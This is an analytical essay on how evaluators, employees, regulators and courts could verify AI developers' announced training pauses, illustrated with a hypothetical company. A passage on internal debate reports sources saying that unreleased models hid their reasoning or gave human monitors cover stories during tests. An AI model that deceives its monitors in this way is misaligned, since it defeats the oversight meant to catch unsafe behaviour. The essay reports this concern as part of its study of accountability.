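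Reuters reported in mid-October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies were asking for more control in private than their public enthusiasm suggested. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to a person who knew about them. Anthropic's demands are weak evidence that its pledge was insincere, because a company's opening demand isn't necessarily its plan and Anthropic gave up its veto in the end. OpenAI has not yet made a comparable concession on access.

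### Attestation

Evaluators see some things for themselves and take others on trust. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees.

Existing documents are usually better evidence of a plan than written answers or interviews, because their writers did not know that a reviewer would read them. A written answer reflects what the company wants to tell the reviewer, though it commits the company to a definite statement. An employee in an interview may reveal more than she intended, but she may also misremember.

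In its June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could send the model tasks and read its raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about "key claims". By sending tasks, METR could test claims about what the model did, but not claims about how OpenAI had trained it or whether a stronger model existed.

An evaluator that depends on a company's evidence can still disagree with the company. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator checking an internal pause would have no such evidence from outside the company.

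Apollo's agreement with OpenAI formalizes this distinction between checking and trusting. Apollo can publish information from its discussions with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI attests to it, meaning that OpenAI formally states that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator works at Northgate under the same rule. Northgate has said that it paused RL from 2 March to 13 April, but an engineer tells her over lunch that his run was going again on 11 March. She cannot publish what he told her, but she can look for records of the run or ask Northgate to attest that no RL took place during the pause.

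A refusal would be evidence that Northgate had not kept to its pause. Suppose she began with odds of 4 to 1 that it had. She thinks a company that kept to its pause would refuse 10% of the time, perhaps because its lawyers dislike signing anything, and one that didn't would refuse 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14, which cuts the odds to about 0.57 to 1, a probability of 36%. If Northgate signs, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

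These figures rest on the assumption that a dishonest company is reluctant to sign, which seems reasonable because a false attestation is harder to explain away later than a vague blog post. The wording matters as much as the signature, though. Northgate could truthfully attest that it "paused reinforcement learning on 2 March" even if it restarted nine days later. To prevent this, she would have to write the statement herself and include the models, the dates and the exceptions.

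The rule has a fair purpose, since gossip about a company is often wrong and doesn't belong in a public report. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether some true statements reach the public with its name on them. If Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, readers would learn little from the refusal.

If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. An engineer who wants to report that a pause ended early is unlikely to do so under that rule, so Apollo may not hear about it. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Through either route, OpenAI would learn what the assessor was asking about, and probably who had spoken to her.

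### Whether the agreements reach a decision to pause

To check an announced pause against a company's internal plans, an evaluator needs to know what training the company had scheduled, how it divided its computing, and who decided to stop and restart. Anthropic's arrangement with METR probably covers most of this, since the company gave compute and training information as examples of what it shows to evaluators because it cannot publish it. Anthropic has not said whether METR can read the messages and minutes that record executives' decisions to pause, and a risk assessment team might not see them.

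In earlier work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed figures on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

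They also published something close to a training schedule. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. So it finished a new model during its partial RL pause that summer or within about a month of it. This fits what Anthropic described, but it would surprise anyone who had read only the headline that the company had paused training.

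METR began that work two days before Anthropic said it would not need a pause on its most capable models, and 19 days before Anthropic disclosed the RL pause. METR's staff were therefore well placed to notice any mismatch between the company's statements and its conduct, but they were there to study the speed of research.

The study predates the employee-like access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study was separate from the commitment to embedded evaluators. No report from the October arrangement seems to have come out by the end of November.

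METR already had its new access when Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November. This appears to be the first pause announced by either company when an outsider already had access like an employee's. METR could therefore check whether the run had really been on the schedule in October and whether the six-week postponement delayed it at all. METR is not known to have publicly confirmed or disputed the postponement, and Anthropic's announcement did not require it to.

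METR can also help check conditional pledges, where the developer is normally the only judge of whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the acceleration study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Neither judgement required Anthropic to stop, because in February it had removed its commitment to pause.

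OpenAI's agreements with evaluators focus on how its models behave and cover its training decisions only incidentally. The agreement with METR is the most promising for checking those decisions. OpenAI said METR would examine "our largest reinforcement learning run to date", including its checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. This may be the run that OpenAI held back until 28 August, though the company hasn't said so. If it is, and the files keep their dates, METR could see whether OpenAI interrupted the run or had not yet started it, which the company's posts leave unclear. METR could also see when any training stopped, but not necessarily why.

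Apollo's team will see training records for agreed models and periods. If OpenAI agrees to a period that begins in October, the team will have no reason to see anything from the summer's pauses. The team will also examine models in internal use, and might notice if staff kept using a model OpenAI said it had withdrawn.

Transluce's access extends beyond transcripts and safety documents but has no obvious connection to schedules or computing. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are usually the ones affected by a training pause. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor training runs, so they may well know the same day if one stops. But they are there to help OpenAI improve its models, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

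### The records that would confirm a pause

Northgate's evaluator could start with records that the company's staff and machines already produce. She would not need the special hardware that governments might use to verify each other's pauses.

| Record | What she looks for | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs, 2 March to 13 April | Any job that changed the weights of a covered model | Staff may have labelled training as something else |
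| Training schedule as of 1 March | The RL that Northgate had planned for those six weeks | Planners may have scheduled more than they expected to run |
| Training schedule as of 3 March | Which runs moved, and to what dates | Managers may keep the real plan in another file |
| Order to stop | The models it covers and the exceptions | Managers may have granted more exceptions later by message |
| Restart approval | Who approved it, when, and on what evidence | Someone may have signed it after the restart |

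A computing cluster's job log lists every task the cluster runs, with the start and end times, the number of chips and the person who submitted it. An evaluator should pay little attention to the job names. An evaluation does not need to save new weights, so a job called "evaluation" that wrote a new checkpoint on 20 March would need an explanation.

The schedule from before the announcement is the record most likely to change a reader's view. Suppose the 1 March version had no RL on the covered models until 10 April, because Northgate's engineers were busy preparing new tasks. The six-week pause would then have delayed the work by three days. Northgate would have done everything it announced, but it would have presented an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice for safety. If the schedule instead had 8,000 chips assigned to RL from 3 March, the pause clearly held up planned work, and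 the log would record what those chips did.

The evaluator can use the restart approval to check whether the stated condition had any effect. Northgate said it would resume "once we are satisfied with our progress". If the approval of 13 April cites a safety test that finished on the 11th, and an earlier draft was rejected because the test had failed, the condition had some effect. If managers booked the chips for 13 April before anyone had run the test, they had probably set the date in advance, though the six-week pause could still have been real.

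She should compare these files with records that other people kept for their own purposes. If Northgate rents its chips, the supplier's invoices provide a total that Northgate's managers did not write. Staff messages are also useful, because engineers complain when they lose their computing and usually mention it when they get it back. These messages are probably the hardest record to fake, since Northgate would need hundreds of people to write convincing complaints about a false pause. An evaluator can make this check only if she can read the company's Slack.

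If Northgate has kept its logs, an evaluator can reconstruct the pause months later, so it matters less whether she was there at the time. But an evaluator who is already on site and free to publish could report a restart within days, whereas OpenAI waited three weeks to announce its restart in October.

### What the public gets to read

Much of this could remain private. In METR's November study of Anthropic, the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz noted that the missing parts included METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

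McCandlish accepted this, writing "We redacted a lot" and acknowledging that it made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. The argument is self-serving but reasonable. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, even though they were awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. It could also list the important evidence it had to leave out. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

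The same defence would be much weaker for a pause. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from "Northgate ran no reinforcement learning on models A and B between 2 March and 13 April". Developers might have good reasons to hide how many chips a run used or what the postponed model was for, but an evaluator could leave those out and still confirm the dates. If a company redacted the dates, readers would be right to wonder why, particularly since Anthropic has let METR publish the months when it finished training unreleased models.

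Apollo's terms offer some protection by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and many unfavourable facts are also confidential. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's executives will read them even if the public does not.

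### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet that standard. According to its own update, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it needs a developer's money less than most small nonprofits would.

Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is a more doubtful case. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The people who run the joint business group presumably care a good deal about keeping Anthropic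 as a client, though Accenture as a whole may be too large to depend on any one client.

Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors and never made payment depend on the results. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it could also have been holding out for a better price.

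The risk of losing access may put more pressure on evaluators than money does. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individuals Transluce sends. OpenAI has a security reason for this, since someone with access to its training code could take secrets to a rival. But if an evaluator embarrasses OpenAI in January, the company may never schedule the broader assessment planned for early 2027. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But a bank cannot remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

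So far, the evaluators have not acted as if they feared losing their access. METR questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below its warning threshold, and Transluce contradicted the most flattering description of its own agreement before the work began. Lack of time may limit them more. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A single pause would involve far fewer records, and a person could read most of them without AI agents if the company agreed to hand them over.

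## Employees' accounts and legal duties to tell the truth

Employees are the best witnesses to a pause, if they are willing to talk. An engineer whose training run stops knows about it that day, while evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. Regulators and courts usually know much less than employees, but they can order a company to produce its records and penalise it for lying.

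### The debate over keeping models internal

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a cover story.

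According to these sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills did not report that OpenAI or Anthropic had adopted either option, although the headline, "models too powerful to ever release", makes the matter sound settled. If either company releases a stronger model in January, it will not have gone back on any plan described in the article.

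An internal-only policy could easily be mistaken for a pause. The company would stop releasing models but could keep training them and using them in its own research, and the public would lose its main way of learning how capable they had become. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but said that Anthropic might hold back even at a cost and cited delays in pretraining a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Axios published, neither company denied that the debates were taking place.

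### Weighing anonymous sources

Axios's article draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but its value as evidence depends more on what each person saw. A researcher who ran the tests can say how a model behaved but may not know what the chief executive has decided to do about it. Axios described some of its sources as having direct knowledge of the implications of releasing the models, which is not the same as direct knowledge of executives' plans. The article is therefore better evidence of staff's worries than of what either company will do.

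The sources also need to have learned what they know independently. Suppose a source is twice as likely to describe a plan if the plan exists as if it does not. Five sources who got their information independently would multiply the odds that the plan exists by 2⁵, or 32, while five who all read the same message from a colleague would multiply them by only about 2. Outsiders usually can't tell whether sources are independent, because a reporter who explained how each source knew would risk exposing that source.

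Later coverage makes the Axios account look more widely sourced without adding evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeated the account and collected reactions to it, including one from Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional hearing would add evidence, since members could ask named witnesses what they had seen themselves, and lying to Congress is a crime.

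Employees' motives for talking to reporters are hard to judge. By October, according to one signatory, 1,386 people had signed the employees' letter asking the government to help slow development, so those who talk to a reporter about AI's dangers may be more alarmed than their colleagues. But many employees own shares, and Anthropic had only just gone public. A source there who said the company might be unable to sell its best models was speaking against her own financial interest, which makes her more credible. However, claiming that a model is too powerful to release can make the company that built it look good.

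Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This is outside support for the account's claim that the companies have much stronger models than they sell, but not for its claim that they may never sell those models.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

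Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he was told that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied doing so.

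OpenAI rejected their explanation. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

The two sides may agree on more than it seems. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report, which said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. So contact with outsiders was probably part of the case against them. The two sides still disagree about whether the researchers passed on anything they had no right to share, and whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken people for the same thing.

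OpenAI has not published its findings, and as thezvi concedes, it may have good legal and practical reasons not to. The former employees have their own reputations to protect. An investigator would want to know what the policy was at the time, when OpenAI began looking into the three, and how it treated other staff who had sent METR similar material.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may deal with them. OpenAI's leadership told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. thezvi objects that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo the following month allowed the evaluators to deal only with approved employees, which was probably not the rule the three had hoped for.

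### How fear of dismissal affects what outsiders learn

According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with OpenAI. But staff may well be afraid even if the company had excellent grounds for the dismissals. Until they know what the three dismissed employees did wrong, their safest course is to avoid evaluators and reporters altogether.

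Their silence then tells outsiders much less. Suppose 40 engineers at Northgate would know if RL had restarted during an announced pause, and each has a 5% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them talks is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Silence is therefore some evidence that Northgate kept to its pause. Silence was certain if the company kept to it, because there was nothing to tell, and had a probability of 0.13 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.13, or nearly 8, which raises odds of 4 to 1 that the company kept its word to about 31 to 1.

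Now suppose Northgate fires three people for talking to outsiders, and each engineer's chance of speaking falls to 0.5%. The chance that all 40 keep quiet is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.82. The ratio is only 1.2, and the odds rise to just 4.9 to 1, so hearing nothing is now very weak evidence.

OpenAI's 1 October restart came around the time of the dismissals and seems to have gone unreported for three weeks, though many employees must have known about it. They may have kept quiet out of fear, or because they saw nothing wrong with the restart.

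Fear also affects who speaks. The people most likely to speak are those who have already left, whose knowledge goes out of date, and those alarmed enough to risk their jobs. An engineer who thinks a pause was real but a week shorter than announced may be the most useful witness, but she is unlikely to take that risk.

### One sentence under six sets of rules

Suppose it is early 2027, and Northgate has become a large listed company with customers in Europe. It announces a safety measure: "We have paused training of our most capable model." But its engineers are still adjusting the model's weights in jobs labelled "evaluation".

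| Rules | Who could demand proof | What they must show | Northgate's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | It spoke in good faith and reasonably |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | A false statement of a kind the Act covers | The pause had nothing to do with the risks the Act covers |
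| EU AI Act | European Commission | That Northgate gave the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The model was still in research and not on the market |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | Customers did not care about an unreleased model |
| US securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or shareholders in a lawsuit | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Investors lost nothing by it |
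| White House Accord | Nobody | Nothing | It needs none |

Northgate might argue that "training" meant pretraining, which had stopped. Under most of these laws that would not be enough, because a statement can mislead even if each word is defensible. The test is what a reasonable reader would have understood, which is a stricter standard than the literal one that most of the 2026 announcements meet.

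### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The sentence would probably count as a statement about managing such a risk if Northgate had paused because its model could break into banks, but it would not if Northgate had paused because the model was rude to customers.

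Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so the attorney general would want evidence of what Northgate's managers knew on the day, such as a message approving the "evaluation" label. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

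A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a conditional pledge to pause becomes a legal duty if the framework includes it. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. California's ability to enforce OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models may depend on whether the company's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document, incorporates that clause.

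SB 53 is unusual because it covers models that only staff use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a reporter could not use one to get Northgate's. The Act also does not require a company to report that it has started or ended a pause.

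The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem, but not to journalists or evaluators such as METR.

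That omission matters for anyone in the position of the three OpenAI researchers. Korbak also said he had spent months raising concerns at work about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and that he believed raising them was the real reason for his dismissal. Complaints to managers can qualify for protection. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. To do that, it would probably have to produce the kind of findings OpenAI has kept private.

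New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will not cover announcements made in 2026. It largely follows California's approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she announced terms that include penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report dangers or legal violations to a supervisor or a public body, again with no mention of private evaluators.

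### The European Commission and the FTC

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to letting an official ask Northgate whether it stopped. Article 91 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. If Northgate had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

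Northgate's blog post would not itself trigger that fine, because it was not an answer to a request from the Commission. Any such request must state a legal basis and a purpose, so the Commission could not demand the company's schedules without a reason. The Act also largely excludes research on models before they reach the market. Northgate could therefore argue that the Commission had no authority over a model no customer had ever used. That argument would be much weaker if Northgate was training an update to a product already on sale in Europe.

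The FTC enforces a broader and much older rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the agency's longstanding policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, so Northgate could not defend itself by showing that a press officer honestly believed what she wrote about the pause.

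The difficulty is showing that a statement was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a customer's decision. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care whether the company is training some other model, but a bank that chose Northgate for its caution might care a lot. The FTC has protected business customers too. Retirements and restricted releases fit the rule better than training pauses do, because they concern products that people pay for.

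The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to provide documents, written answers or testimony before the agency has accused it of anything. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry is not known to cover the pauses. If it does, FTC staff could ask for the schedules and restart approvals that nobody outside the companies has seen. Staff would normally keep what they received confidential while the inquiry was open.

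### The White House Accord

None of these powers backs the one-page accord that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. CNBC quotes its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord encourages companies to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding".

Northgate could sign the accord and then announce a false pause without facing a penalty under the accord. But a voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, even where no law required the company to make them. If Northgate told customers that an outside auditor checks its safety controls and no auditor had visited, the agency could act on that claim.

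Some legislators want to make outside checks more formal. CNBC reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar provision. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, designed the approach and proposes that governments license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman said that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licensed verifier could check a pause only if the safety criteria covered pauses.

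### What a company tells its investors

Securities law deals with plans and intentions in more detail than the other regimes do. Northgate might tell investors three things about its pause:

- "We have paused training." This is a statement of fact, true or false on the day.
- "We intend to keep it paused until our safeguards pass a test." This is a statement of present intention. It is false if managers have already booked the chips for Monday.
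- "We expect to resume by April." This is a forecast, and missing the date does not make it a lie.

In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that Wharf, a Hong Kong company, had committed securities fraud by selling another firm an option to buy shares in its cable television business while secretly intending never to honour it. Wharf's internal documents suggested this intention.

A 1995 law protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a failed forecast if it labelled the forecast as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. This protection does not cover statements of present fact or forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts can still excuse a forecast in an offering if the company gave specific warnings alongside it.

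Investors who buy under a prospectus containing a material falsehood can sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. If the falsehood is in an ordinary announcement after the listing, they generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

In most securities fraud cases, plaintiffs also cannot demand documents until a judge has ruled that their complaint is detailed enough to proceed. They therefore need good evidence of the lie before they can get the files that would prove it. Lawyers often get this evidence from former employees, whom the complaint describes by job but does not name. Judges ask whether a person in that job would have known what the former employee claims, much as a careful reader asks about Axios's sources.

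The SEC can subpoena records during an investigation, so it does not have to wait for them. It also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An engineer who knew that Northgate had lied to investors about a pause would have a strong financial reason to tell the SEC.

Securities law is a weak safeguard against sham pauses because it protects investors, and a sham pause might not hurt them. If Northgate secretly kept training, its next product would arrive sooner than if it had paused. Shareholders would have a claim mainly if the lie came out and the share price fell. A company would be in more obvious legal trouble if it secretly paused and let investors believe its next model was on schedule.

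### What Anthropic's prospectus says about delays

These stricter rules for offerings applied to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

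That disclosure is better evidence of a real delay than a blog post would be. Anthropic reported a delay of about six weeks in October, and Amodei announced a six-week postponement in November. Either Anthropic postponed pretraining twice, or investors heard about the postponement before everyone else did. If investors heard first, the plan existed weeks before the announcement.

The prospectus's other statements about holding back models are much less definite. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides on development and release case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers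 Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Because saying it "may" delay a model commits Anthropic to no particular action, the wording would mislead investors only if the company had already decided to withhold a particular model and described that decision as a possibility.

thezvi read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and thought that it played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. This may say more about lawyers than about plans. Investors can sue over a promise that proves too generous, so a company has good reason to promise them less than it tells the public.

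The financial disclosures show that a long pause would be expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, and that the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in an earlier draft, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Managers would therefore face heavy pressure to cut short a pause of several months.

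Sharma asks who could insist on the delay if the chief executive objected. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' AI already poses. The trust can elect most of the board. But thezvi notes that the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

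Ordinary shareholders have little say at Anthropic. Sharma writes that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say this gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A shareholder who thought Anthropic had ended a pause too soon would find it hard to prove that it had breached such a broad duty.

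Investigators can compare the filed prospectus with the confidential drafts, which companies must make public before they start marketing their shares. Reuters found more risk disclosures in the October filing than in the draft it had seen in September. The SEC also normally publishes its staff's questions about a prospectus and the company's answers, but it waits at least 20 business days after the offering is approved, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. If the staff asked when the delayed training run was due to start, the reply would be one of the few written statements about a pause that a company had to make to a regulator.
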